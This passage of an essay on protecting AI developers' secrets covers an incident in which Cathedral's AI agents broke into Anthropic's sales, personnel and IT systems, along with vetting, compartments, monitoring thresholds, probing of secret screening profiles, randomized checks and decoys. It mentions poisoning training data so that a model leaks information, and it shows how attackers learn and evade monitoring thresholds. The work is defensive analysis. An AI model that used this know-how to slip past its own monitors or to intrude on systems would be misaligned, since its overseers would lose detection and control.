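Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. This is compatible with Cathedral's claim that the hack took hours if Cathedral counted only the time its agents took to find the route that worked. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day.

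The two companies disagree about how serious this was, and both have an interest in the answer. Cathedral sells AI security tools and called the result a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not fully reporting what it had done. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for The Washington Post. He judged the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he called the risk from connected applications common and difficult, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

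Anthropic's own software is hard for outsiders to study, but other companies also used its business tools, so attackers could learn about those elsewhere. The connections between these tools and its other systems were particular to Anthropic, and in this case keeping them secret protected it for less than a day. Cathedral told the suppliers about the flaws but did not name the suppliers publicly, which withheld a useful part of the layout from other attackers. Anthropic turned off the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed repairs, so it did not have to depend on their names staying secret.

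Neither company has said publicly whether the agents used stolen credentials. An intruder who takes over business software often doesn't need any, because the intruder gains the standing permission the customer gave the software to read calendars, messages or personnel files. A company can limit the damage by applying least privilege to each product and making its access expire. These limits work even if attackers know every product the company uses.

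Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach the model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. According to Chowdhary, Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. If so, the test does not show how far a thief would have got. The messages about advanced models may matter more than the salaries, since the messages may contain algorithmic insights. A spy could also use the transcripts and job offers to work out who knows what at Anthropic and approach those people directly.

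## Personnel practices: vetting, compartments and staff knowledge

An employee who decides to steal from an AI developer needs little reconnaissance, because they already know how to request a file, who approves requests and which approvers are too busy to ask questions. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that would do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. When the enemy is an insider, the system is already in enemy hands, even if the company has published nothing about its security.

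An insider also has a working key, which Kerckhoffs's enemy lacks. The company's defenses therefore have to hold against someone who knows the system and can log in. The company can limit what one person's credentials open and require a second person's approval for access to the most sensitive files. In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five levels of capability and put insiders at the third, along with criminal groups of about ten professionals who have several months and up to $1 million to spend. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than such a group, but a company must spend about as much to stop the researcher as to stop the group.

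Outsiders can also recruit an insider. In *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson uses a set of imaginary burglars devised by a US Army expert. Derek, a 19-year-old addict, is looking for something to sell. Bruno, an art thief, may have a cleaner's help. Abdurrahman leads a dozen trained, state-backed agents and may have recruited skilled members of the target's staff. A developer that expects states to attack it therefore has to plan for an attacker who has learned how the defenses work from someone who works with them.

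### Vetting: public criteria, private files

Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before giving them access, and often afterwards too. Since June 2017, US agencies have decided who may see classified information under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which are public. The 13 guidelines cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol and the handling of protected information, and describe what raises a concern and what can reduce it. An adjudicator then weighs all the reliable information about a person, good and bad. The adjudicator considers how serious any misconduct was, how long ago it happened and whether someone could use it to pressure the person, and resolves any doubt against the applicant.

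The government also publishes much of the procedure. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), a fact sheet from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, explains how adjudicators weigh a case. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* web page lists directives on lie-detector tests, on what cleared staff must report and on the use of their public social media posts. In 2018, the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter or Special Nuclear Material* added the national criteria to the department's public regulations, so they also govern who may handle material for nuclear weapons.

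The case files, however, are private. A file may record a debt, an affair or a relative abroad, any of which a foreign recruiter could use. Unlike a key, a leaked file can't be replaced, because it describes a person's past. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background files on millions of people. The intruders used credentials stolen from a subcontractor. After the theft, the government could keep using the same vetting criteria, but the people in the files remained exposed.

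Candidates can prepare for vetting by studying the public criteria. Jones, in *The Whole-Person Concept*, a post on a job site for people with clearances, explains how adjudicators will weigh a bankruptcy, a foreign spouse or an old drug charge, and what an applicant can offer in reply. Much of this coaching is harmless. An applicant who pays off a debt because the criteria mention debt is then harder to bribe, and reading the criteria does not change court records or bank statements.

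Deceit is easier where the criteria depend on motives. Under the guideline on allegiance, for example, brief involvement with a violent group counts for less if the person acted out of curiosity or academic interest, so someone willing to lie can learn from the guideline which excuse to give. The guidelines discourage this by treating deliberate falsification as a serious concern in itself, but that works only if investigators discover the lie.

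A spy service can use the criteria to choose its candidates. RAND's list of attacks includes "candidate placement", in which a service trains its own people to become strong applicants for sensitive jobs. Suppose that one in five of a service's volunteers would pass vetting. If it sends five at random, the chance that at least one gets in is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

but on average four of the five fail, and each of them might give the plan away. A service that has read the criteria can turn away unsuitable volunteers itself and send one who will probably pass. Secret criteria would make this harder, though not for long. So many people go through vetting that the service could simply ask some of them what the investigators wanted to know.

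Vetting cannot measure loyalty directly, and secrecy would not fix this more basic weakness. According to the guidelines, "there is no positive test for allegiance", only signs of its absence. Ana Montes, an intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba out of conviction, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for money, both held clearances for years while spying. Both cases occurred under earlier rules, but later rules have not removed this weakness.

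Public criteria also make staff harder to blackmail. Under the guidelines, adjudicators may not draw a negative conclusion from mental health counseling alone, and they consider whether a person reported a problem voluntarily. An employee who knows this has a reason to seek help and to tell the security office about a debt or a foreign contact. If the rules were secret, the employee might hide the problem for fear of losing a clearance, and a recruiter who found out could threaten to reveal it.

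The government is less open about how vetting works in practice. It now checks cleared people continuously, and its systems raise an alert when new information appears. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that contractors complained about the lack of data on how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these alerts, and that the agency is gathering more data. If the agency published the average time to resolve an alert, a spy might learn roughly how long an investigation takes, but not whether he or she is under investigation. The figure would also help employers judge whether the system works.

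### How insights leak through people

Vetting is mainly meant to identify people who might betray their employer, but honest people leak information too. The RAND study covers both groups. In May 2025, its researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco with ten experts, and ten more contributed separately. On worksheets, the experts gave yes-or-no judgments on which attacks were feasible for attackers at each of the five levels and which defenses would work. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find defenses that were too weak or unnecessarily strong. They also interviewed eight experts at length.

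The attackers range from one person with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion. Of the study's 44 ways to obtain an insight, 38 come from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The researchers added six:

- learning from former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- watching or listening from outside a building
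- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information

All but the last work because many insights are small enough to say aloud or show on a screen. In elicitation, for example, the spy seems to be a curious colleague and may ask nothing that sounds improper.

The experts considered attacks through people and through the defender's faulty procedures highly feasible for attackers at every level. Even the amateur with $1,000 could exploit a talkative former employee, an exposed password or a badly configured system. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes and need little technical skill. Keeping the design of the defenses secret does little to stop an attacker who doesn't need to know it.

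These ratings are expert opinions, not counts of actual thefts. Only three of the 20 participants specialized in human intelligence (recruiting and questioning people), and only one in AI research. But participants from different backgrounds overwhelmingly agreed that people were a primary risk, while disagreeing sharply about other matters.

Some real leaks fit the pattern. In an AI Alignment Forum proposal, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe the January 2024 leak of a large model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral had reportedly shared the whole model with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them leaked it. Meta meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the model appeared on the forum 4chan a week after its announcement.

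### Compartments

A company cannot stop every leak, but it can limit how much each person can leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

When Dr. Chen asks about the training team's recipe at a company without compartments, a colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second of RAND's five security levels, the head of the training team gives her only a summary. At the third, the training team and hers have the codewords ALPINE and SUMMIT, and the company logs everything that passes between them. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. At the fifth, Dr. Chen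 does not know who works in ALPINE and sends her question through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content.

The effect on one leak is easy to calculate. Suppose that a company has 200 researchers and ten valuable insights, and that each researcher has a 1% chance of leaking everything they know in a given year, independently of the others. If everyone knows all ten insights, the chance of losing them all is

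1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If the company instead creates ten compartments, each with 20 researchers and one insight, the chance of losing any particular insight is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The chance of losing all ten is then about 4 in 100 million. But the chance that somebody leaks something is still 87%, because compartments only limit how much each leak reveals.

These figures assume that nobody belongs to more than one compartment. If one of the 200 is a research director who knows all ten insights, the chance of losing them all rises 250,000-fold, to about 1%. A spy service would therefore value a membership list, since it shows whom to approach for a particular insight and, above all, who has access to several.

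Compartment boundaries can also reveal information. If a company creates a compartment for an unusual way of preparing training data, a rival that hears of it learns that the method is probably worth copying. The RAND scheme therefore uses nondescriptive codewords and treats the list of their meanings as sensitive.

A company should still assume that both lists will leak. Members of a compartment share rooms, eat lunch together and write code in the same files, so colleagues can often guess who belongs. If the lists leak, the company can change the codewords in an afternoon, but it cannot replace the people. A well-designed compartment still limits the damage, because a spy who recruits a member learns only what that member knows. Hiding the lists makes the spy's work harder, but the company does not have to rely on it.

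A compartment can also be a room. Volkov and colleagues suggest that AI developers let outside auditors examine models in secure reading rooms like those used in intelligence and aerospace. Visitors hand over their phones at the door, the walls block sound and radio signals, and guards watch the entrance. Auditors can work freely inside but cannot easily take anything out except what they remember. The US government publishes its standards for such rooms, but a thief who has studied them still has to get past the guards. The main drawback is inconvenience, and Volkov and colleagues leave open whether the rooms would cut auditors' productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten.

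### What the top levels cost

At RAND's fourth level, staff need approval for travel abroad, must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and are searched when they leave secure areas. They may work remotely only from a few approved locations. At the fifth level, they may not work remotely on insights, and the company may require them to live on site. Only people with government clearances or the equivalent may see the most sensitive insights. A rule that admits only cleared US staff would exclude every foreign researcher, however talented or loyal.

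The fifth level also bars staff from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. This removes the research director from the calculation above, but it makes research harder, because new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that facilities and vetting on this scale will take years to set up and may need government help.

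The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded, soundproof rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. The two sides largely agreed that security was necessary and that strict measures would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

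### Insights and defenses in the same head

Insights are like the message in a cipher, so Kerckhoffs's principle applies only to the defenses around them. Encryption can keep a message unreadable until it reaches the recipient, but it cannot protect an insight in the minds of the people who have to understand it to work with it.

The same people also know the defenses. The table lists some of what a researcher in ALPINE might know.

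| Knowledge | Part of | What a rival gains | What the company can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training recipe | The asset | The insight itself | Develop a better one |
| Who else works in ALPINE | The system | People to approach | Warn them |
| How to request a transfer to SUMMIT | The system | A procedure to imitate | Keep it, if it depends on credentials |
| A password | The keys | A way in | Reset it |

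To decide whether a fact must stay secret, a company can ask what it would lose if a rival learned the fact and did nothing more. If the company would lose its lead in research, the fact is part of the asset and must stay secret. If the rival would still have to break in or deceive or bribe someone, the fact is part of the defense, and the company should plan as if the rival already knew it.

Security procedures and the secrets they protect are hard to separate in conversation. A researcher at a conference might complain that a simple request for data took three approvals. This reveals a little about the defense, which should be able to withstand the disclosure. If the listener asks what data needs three approvals and the researcher answers, the company may lose an insight that it can't make secret again. Training staff to notice when a conversation moves from procedures to secrets is probably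 more useful than forbidding them to mention either, since people who are told to say nothing about their work tend to ignore the rule.

### When people leave

A company can cancel a departing employee's credentials within minutes. At RAND's second level, it also recovers laptops and storage devices, confirms that the employee has deleted company data from personal accounts, and reminds the employee of any confidentiality agreement. These steps cover what the company can take back or check, but they don't remove what the employee remembers.

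Confidentiality agreements help only when people know what they cover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realize that something they know is a company secret. A researcher who has spent three years in one laboratory may think a trick is common knowledge because everybody there used it.

Computer records can reveal that an employee copied files, but they cannot show what the employee remembers. In 2025, US prosecutors published an indictment of a Chinese national who had worked for a large American technology company. They accused him of uploading its confidential technical information before he left to start his own company.

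Researchers' memories of an insight lose value over time. If better algorithms keep halving, about every eight months, the computing power that language models need, a recipe that halves it again is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. A company could keep a departing researcher on the payroll for that long, away from new work. This might not always be enough, because a rival might combine the recipe with its own improvements and stay ahead for longer.

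Every departure also spreads knowledge of the defenses. A company that replaces 15% of its 2,000 employees each year loses 300 people annually. After seven years, it has 2,100 former employees, more than its current staff, and each knows how some part of its security worked. The company can prepare by asking whether a former employee with a good memory and no credentials could get back in. If so, one of its defenses relies on secrecy, perhaps because the help desk still trusts anyone who knows the right jargon.

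### Operations security

Operations security (OPSEC), a doctrine taught by military and intelligence organizations, seems to conflict with open design. It starts from the observation that harmless facts can together reveal a secret. The White House's *National Operations Security Program* (1988), a presidential directive, warned that public information and visible activities could reveal classified work, and required agencies with such work to set up OPSEC programs. *The National OPSEC Program*, an official monograph on the directive, describes the aim as controlling "generally unclassified evidence" of what the government is planning and doing.

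OPSEC has five steps: an organization identifies its critical information, works out who wants it, looks for signs that would reveal it, estimates the risk, and chooses countermeasures. Suppose an AI developer is about to train a much larger model. One engineer complains online that every computer is busy, another posts about cancelling a holiday, and a recruiter advertises for specialists in a new type of chip. None of them has revealed a secret, but a rival who reads all three posts may guess that a large training run is coming. To prevent this, the developer would ask its staff not to post such things.

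This advice is sound, and most of it does not conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle. OPSEC mainly protects capabilities and intentions, which are part of the asset being protected. A planned training run is like a troopship's route in that no key can replace its secrecy, so silence may be the only protection available. The advice conflicts with the principle when a company also hides how its defenses work. Even then, the company can withhold a detail with little effort if few people need it. Anderson gives the example of a data center in an unmarked building, whose anonymity depends on limiting how many people know the address.

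How well these practices work depends on how well people keep secrets. Roger Johnston, who assessed security weaknesses at Argonne, a US national laboratory, writes in *Physical Security Maxims* (2008) that "people and organizations can't keep secrets." His list also includes Shannon's maxim, to which he adds that security based on long-term secrets is a bad idea. He calls the maxims cynical and tongue-in-cheek but correct 80 to 90% of the time. He gives no data for that figure, and the maxims are one experienced observer's impressions. RAND's experts had a similar impression 17 years later, and worried that secrets would get out through casual conversations and conference talks.

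Johnston also thought that careless employees do more harm than malicious ones. This supports training staff in OPSEC, which RAND recommends from its second level up, but such training has limits. Staff have to guess what to withhold unless someone tells them which information is critical. If a company gives all 2,000 employees a list of sensitive topics, however, the list can also guide spies. Short lists for each team reduce this problem, as compartments do for insights.

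Keeping the rules themselves secret also harms honest staff. Employees may break a rule without knowing it exists, and they cannot defend a decision against a standard that nobody will show them. RAND's scheme requires a safe way to report security concerns, again from the second level up, but staff can hardly report a flaw in a procedure they have never seen. Johnston observed that organizations fear loyal people who point out weaknesses more than they fear their enemies, and a secret rule gives managers an easy way to dismiss such people.

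The US vetting system shows that a security organization can avoid much of this. Applicants can read the criteria, and those who lose a clearance can usually ask for a review, but other people's files stay closed. The government also publishes advice on insider threats. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* that the US cybersecurity agency reissued its guide in September with new case studies, which potential insiders can also read. An AI developer could likewise give its staff every rule they must follow or could be dismissed under, and withhold the names of people in sensitive compartments and the details of current investigations.

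## Monitoring, random checks and decoys

A company monitors its staff, buildings and networks because some attackers will get past its access controls and vetting. This monitoring seems to depend on secrecy, since a thief who knows where the cameras point can stay out of view. Swire thought that hiding a defense usually fails against repeated attacks, but he made an exception for surveillance. Attackers learn where a hidden pit is when someone falls in, but they learn nothing about a hidden camera from being recorded, however often they trespass. He concluded that open code may suit firewalls but not intrusion detection (looking for signs of a break-in), although accountability might still be a reason to be open about surveillance. OpenAI's decision to withhold how it detects intruders fits this advice.

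A camera stays hidden only if its owner is careful about using what it records. If the owner publishes pictures of trespassers, later trespassers can work out the camera's location from the angle. Swire gives the example of a First World War telegram in which Germany offered Mexico territory in the United States in return for an alliance. British intelligence deciphered it and wanted the Americans to read it, but first made the leak appear to come from within the Mexican government, so that Germany would not suspect that its cipher had been broken.

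A company has the same difficulty when it dismisses someone for copying files. The person's colleagues learn that the company monitors copying, and perhaps roughly how much copying prompts an investigation. The staff who run the monitoring know much more, and some will eventually leave. Swire's exception therefore applies most strongly to outsiders.

### What an attacker gains from a known threshold

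Monitoring software often raises an alarm when a measurement passes a set level, called a threshold. Suppose a company's software raises an alarm when an account opens more than 500 files in a day, and a thief with a working account wants to copy 20,000 files. A thief who knows the threshold can copy 500 files a day and finish in 40 days without setting off the alarm. A thief who does not know it might try 1,000 on the first day and set off the alarm, or cautiously copy 100 a day and take 200 days, which is 160 days longer.

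The company could lower the threshold to 100, but honest employees sometimes open many files too. If 0.1% of its 2,000 employees open more than 500 files on a typical day, the company has two false alarms a day to investigate. If 5% open more than 100, the lower threshold would produce 100 false alarms a day, and investigators would soon stop taking them seriously. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, account for this problem in their model of where to place sensors by capping the chance that any of them gives a false alarm. The number of files honest employees open thus largely determines how low the threshold can be, and an insider who knows how colleagues work can make a good guess at it.

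Adding a second threshold over a longer period makes knowing the first less useful. If the software also raises an alarm at more than 2,000 files in any 30 days, a thief who knows both numbers needs about nine months to copy all 20,000 files without triggering an alarm. Like a limit on outgoing data, the longer threshold slows even a thief who knows about it, but it does not protect an insight that fits in one file.

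### Learning a secret profile by probing

Attackers can also discover what a secret rule does by testing it. In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced Computer Assisted Passenger Screening (CAPS) to choose airline passengers for extra checks. The software compared each passenger's record of ticket purchases with a secret profile of terrorists and calculated a score. It flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few others at random. Outsiders knew that the profile flagged between 3% and 8% of passengers, but the government did not publish the exact figure or the profile, arguing that doing so would let criminals easily defeat the system.

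Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that terrorists could defeat it without learning the profile. Flagged passengers could tell that the system had chosen them, because staff searched their bags, questioned them or escorted them to the gate. CAPS was therefore more like Swire's pit than his camera. A terrorist group could exploit this in four steps:

1. The group sends a member on a flight without a weapon, and the member notes whether staff carry out extra checks.
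2. If they do, the group tries another member.
3. The group continues until it finds someone the system consistently ignores.
4. It sends that person on the real attack.

Suppose that an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and that the basic check catches one 25% of the time. If the airport picks the 8% at random, its chance of catching the terrorist is

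0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%,

and no amount of probing changes this. If it instead picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, the chance depends on the probability *c* that the profile flags this particular terrorist:

0.75 × (0.02 + *c*) + 0.25 × (0.98 − *c*).

A profile that flags half of all terrorists (*c* = 0.5) would catch 51% of those who do not probe, far more than random selection would. But if the group has found a member whom the profile never flags (*c* = 0), the chance of catching that member falls to 26%, worse than with random selection.

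A real group can make only a few test flights, and after each one it still can't be sure whether a member will be flagged on the next. Chakrabarti and Strauss had no access to real scores, so they tried several assumptions about how well the profile separated terrorists from other passengers. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each assumption and each number of test flights. The profile did worse than random selection once the group required four flights without a flag, and was useless after six. A more accurate profile made little difference, because the group needs only one member who gets through.

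Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that probing can also discourage an attack. They imagined a lone terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging this person. The attack would then succeed 15% of the time after a flag and 80% of the time without one. A terrorist who does not probe expects to succeed with probability

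0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%,

and goes ahead. One who probes gives up after a flag and attacks otherwise, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%.

This result depends heavily on the terrorist acting alone. With the same numbers, a group of two whose scores are independent has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of finding a member whom the profile does not flag, and the group's chance of success rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett questioned whether groups have many members with independent scores, since intelligence services may know that the members are connected. The value of a secret profile depends on how many different people an attacker can send, which the defender rarely knows.

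Both papers favor improving the basic check that everyone goes through. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising this check's success rate from 25% to 40% increases the chance of catching a terrorist under random selection from 29% to 43%. Martonosi and Barnett suggested detectors that find plastic explosives as well as metal. Knowing about such a detector helps terrorists much less than knowing whom a profile ignores.

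An AI developer could repeat the mistake of CAPS if it scores its employees for signs of insider risk and interviews every high scorer the next day. A dishonest employee could copy slightly more files each week until they are called for an interview, and then stay just below that level. To prevent this, the company can watch high scorers without telling them, or conceal the reason for its interviews. For example, if it interviews 20 people a month, six because of their scores and 14 at random, an employee who gets an interview knows only that there is a 30% chance that a high score caused it. An employee who goes years without an interview can still infer that their score is probably low.

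### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

Random selection worked in the airport example even though the terrorists knew about it. A company can similarly announce how likely a check is and keep secret only whom or what it will check next. The outcome of each draw is then a key that the company can easily replace every day, and an attacker who learns one day's draw still can't predict the next.

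Suppose a building has one guard and two doors. The files behind the first door are worth 4 to a thief, and those behind the second are worth 1. The thief tries one door and gets the files behind it unless the guard is there. The company loses whatever the thief gains. If the thief knows that the guard always stands at the first door, the thief will try the second and the company will lose 1. If the thief knows that the guard always stands at the second door, the company will lose 4.

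Now let the guard stand at the first door with probability *p*, drawn afresh each night. The thief can expect to gain 4(1 − *p*) at the first door and *p* at the second. The company limits the larger of these by making them equal:

4(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 0.8.

Suppose a company can guard only one of two doors at a time, and a thief would gain 4 through the first door, 1 through the second, and nothing if caught. If the company picks the door at random, guarding the first with 80% probability and the second with 20%, the thief can expect to gain only 0.8 at either door, even if the company publishes these odds. The odds must reflect what each door protects. If the company tossed a coin instead, the thief would try the first door and expect to gain 2.

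Each night's draw still has to stay secret. A thief who could see it would always choose the unguarded door and gain an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, twice as much as without seeing it.

Hiding the policy as well would help only against a thief who reasons badly. Suppose the thief knows only what is behind the doors, and tries the first door with probability 20% and the second with probability 80%. If the guard is at the first door, the thief can gain only from the second, and expects 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the guard is at the second, the thief can gain only from the first, and expects 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The thief can be sure of an expected gain of 0.8 without any information about the guard, and the company can hold the thief to 0.8 without hiding the policy.

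The guard's position is a very weak key compared with a password. The guard can be at only two doors, and because one is more likely than the other, the position has about 0.7 bits of entropy. It protects the building because the thief has only one guess and meets the guard if it is wrong. It would fail against a thief who could look through a window before choosing, or run away and try the other door.

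### Security games and the Los Angeles airport

Researchers call problems of this kind security games. In the usual version, a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to the odds of each deployment, and the attacker observes those odds before choosing a target. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains why the attacker is assumed to know the odds but not the next deployment. The attacker watches the defender's past actions, but has to plan the attack before the defender randomly picks the next deployment. This assumption fits a group that needs weeks to prepare better than an employee who can glance down the corridor and act at once.

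Lin and colleagues give an example with two routes to two targets and one perfect sensor. If an attack comes along the unwatched route, the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If it comes along the watched route, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. An attacker who can see where the sensor is uses the other route, and the defender loses 1. If the defender tosses a coin to decide where to put the sensor and hides the result, the attacker's best choice is to attack along both routes. One attack then succeeds and the other fails, so the defender's net payoff is 0.

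The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this approach since August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a program called ARMOR that selects the roads for their vehicle checkpoints and, since November 2007, the terminals for their dog patrols. The airport has too few officers to cover everything, and anyone could learn a fixed timetable by watching. ARMOR weights the possible targets by importance, allows for several types of attacker, and calculates the best probability of guarding each place, assuming that attackers know these probabilities. It then uses them to draw a random schedule.

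In such games, a defender can gain from attackers knowing the odds. In a small example by Pita and colleagues, a defender who acts at the same time as the attacker gets a payoff of 2. If the defender first commits to choosing between two actions with equal probability, the attacker responds differently and the defender's payoff rises to 3.5. This cannot happen in the two-door example, where one side's loss is the other's gain, but the interests of many real attackers and defenders are not exactly opposed.

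Announced odds work only if attackers believe them, and a company could promise random checks and then skip them to save money. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the usual answer is that a defender can build a reputation for keeping to the odds, but only if attackers watch for long enough. This works for checkpoints on a public road but less well for audits that nobody sees. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the dilemma this creates for a defender who does not know whether the attacker has been watching. The guard does not face this dilemma, since 80% is the best choice in either case. Lin and colleagues identify broader conditions under which a defender does equally well whether or not the attacker observes the odds.

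The police said they were extremely pleased with ARMOR after a six-month trial, but their approval does not show that it prevented any attacks. Its schedules are the best use of the available officers only if the values people enter for each target are accurate. Officers can override a schedule, and the program warns them when a change may make it worse.

Adjusting a random schedule can easily make it predictable. Swire mentions that the Germans forbade certain Enigma settings that replaced a letter with its neighbor in the alphabet, because these seemed too easy to guess. The Allies discovered the rule and had fewer settings to test. Suppose a manager similarly decides that the guard should never spend more than four nights in a row at the first door. Under the original odds, runs of four are common, since the guard has a 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% chance of spending any four consecutive nights there. A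 thief who knows the manager's rule and sees such a run can take the files worth 4 on the fifth night without risk.

An AI developer could use random checks for searches at exits or for audits of approved file transfers. If it audits 5% of transfers, chosen at random, an employee who makes 20 improper transfers has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance that auditors will examine at least one. If the company publishes the rate, the employee can do the same calculation but cannot tell which transfers are safe. The employee's best response is to make fewer transfers, which also limits the theft. However, someone has to run the draw, and a spy would want to recruit that person. The company can reduce this risk by having a computer make each draw only after the transfer has taken place.

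### When secrecy or deception does better

Some defenses, such as stronger walls, stay in place for years, and a company that builds them must decide whether to let attackers know. In the model in *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), strengthening one location makes attacks on the others more likely, and the defender prefers to make her choices public. A visible defense can steer attackers towards places where they will do less harm.

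Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, looked for cases in which secrecy or lying works better than telling the truth. In each period, a defender pays either for short-term measures such as patrols or for lasting ones such as walls. She can tell the attacker the truth about her choice, lie or stay silent. The attacker then decides whether to attack. Zhuang and colleagues made truth the cheapest option and lying the most expensive to avoid favoring secrecy from the start.

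The results depend on whether the attacker knows what kind of defender he faces. Zhuang and colleagues report that earlier models favored truthful disclosure when he did. In one of their own examples, he does not know whether the defender's patrols are weak or strong. The target is worth 20 to him, and an attack succeeds one time in three against weak patrols and one time in five against strong ones, so his expected gain before costs is about 6.7 against weak patrols and 4 against strong ones. The table shows how the outcome depends on the cost of an attack.

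| Cost of an attack | Attacker | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always attacks | Both tell the truth |
| 4 | Attacks both at first, then only the weak one | The strong one stays silent at first |
| 6 | Attacks defenders who tell the truth at first, and some who stay silent | The strong one stays silent at first, and the weak one sometimes copies her |
| 8 | Never attacks | Both tell the truth |

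Silence helps only at intermediate costs, when the attacker's decision depends on which defender he faces. At a cost of 4, only the strong defender finds silence worthwhile, so the attacker recognizes her by it and does not attack her in the next period. Her secrecy therefore protects her by revealing her strength rather than through obscurity.

Lying does rely on the attacker's ignorance. In another example, a defender finds patrols unusually expensive, so she builds lasting defenses but announces patrols, and the attacker stays away. The lie works only once if he can see in the next period what she really built, but she can repeat it if he never finds out.

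These results come from numerical examples with two kinds of defender and two periods, so they don't establish general laws. Where a game had several possible outcomes, Zhuang and colleagues chose among those with the highest combined payoff for both sides, which they admit may be unrealistic for enemies. The examples still suggest which attackers a company might influence by hiding its spending. A state that badly wants an AI developer's model weights will probably attack no matter what the developer announces, like the attacker whose costs are low. A criminal group choosing among several companies is more likely to respond to such signals.

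### Decoys

A decoy is a fake machine, file or account that resembles a real one but has no legitimate use. Anyone who touches it is probably an intruder, so it gives fewer false alarms than a system that triggers when ordinary activity passes a threshold. It also wastes the intruder's time. Some specialists argue that decoys work much better when attackers don't know about them, while others suggest that attackers who know there are decoys will start to suspect real machines too.

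Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, tested both ideas with professional red teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the experiment's design. Each participant spent a day exploring and attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real in network scans but that no attack could break into. They also told about half the participants with decoys and about half of those without that "there may be deception on the network." The final analysis included 123 participants across the resulting four groups.

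The researchers recorded keystrokes, network traffic, screens and the participants' own reports. Among other things, they measured how often participants tried to use EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows machines, against the real machines.

| Average per participant | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
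| Detected EternalBlue attempts on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Alarms from decoys | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |

Decoys slowed the participants down. Those who faced them reported significantly fewer successful attacks, and 52% of their commands that named a particular machine named a decoy. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a defender watching the alarms would have had a warning in every case.

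Telling participants about possible deception did not make the decoys less effective. Those who were told aimed their main attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for the others, and set off the first alarm after about 12 minutes rather than 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that many went looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy).

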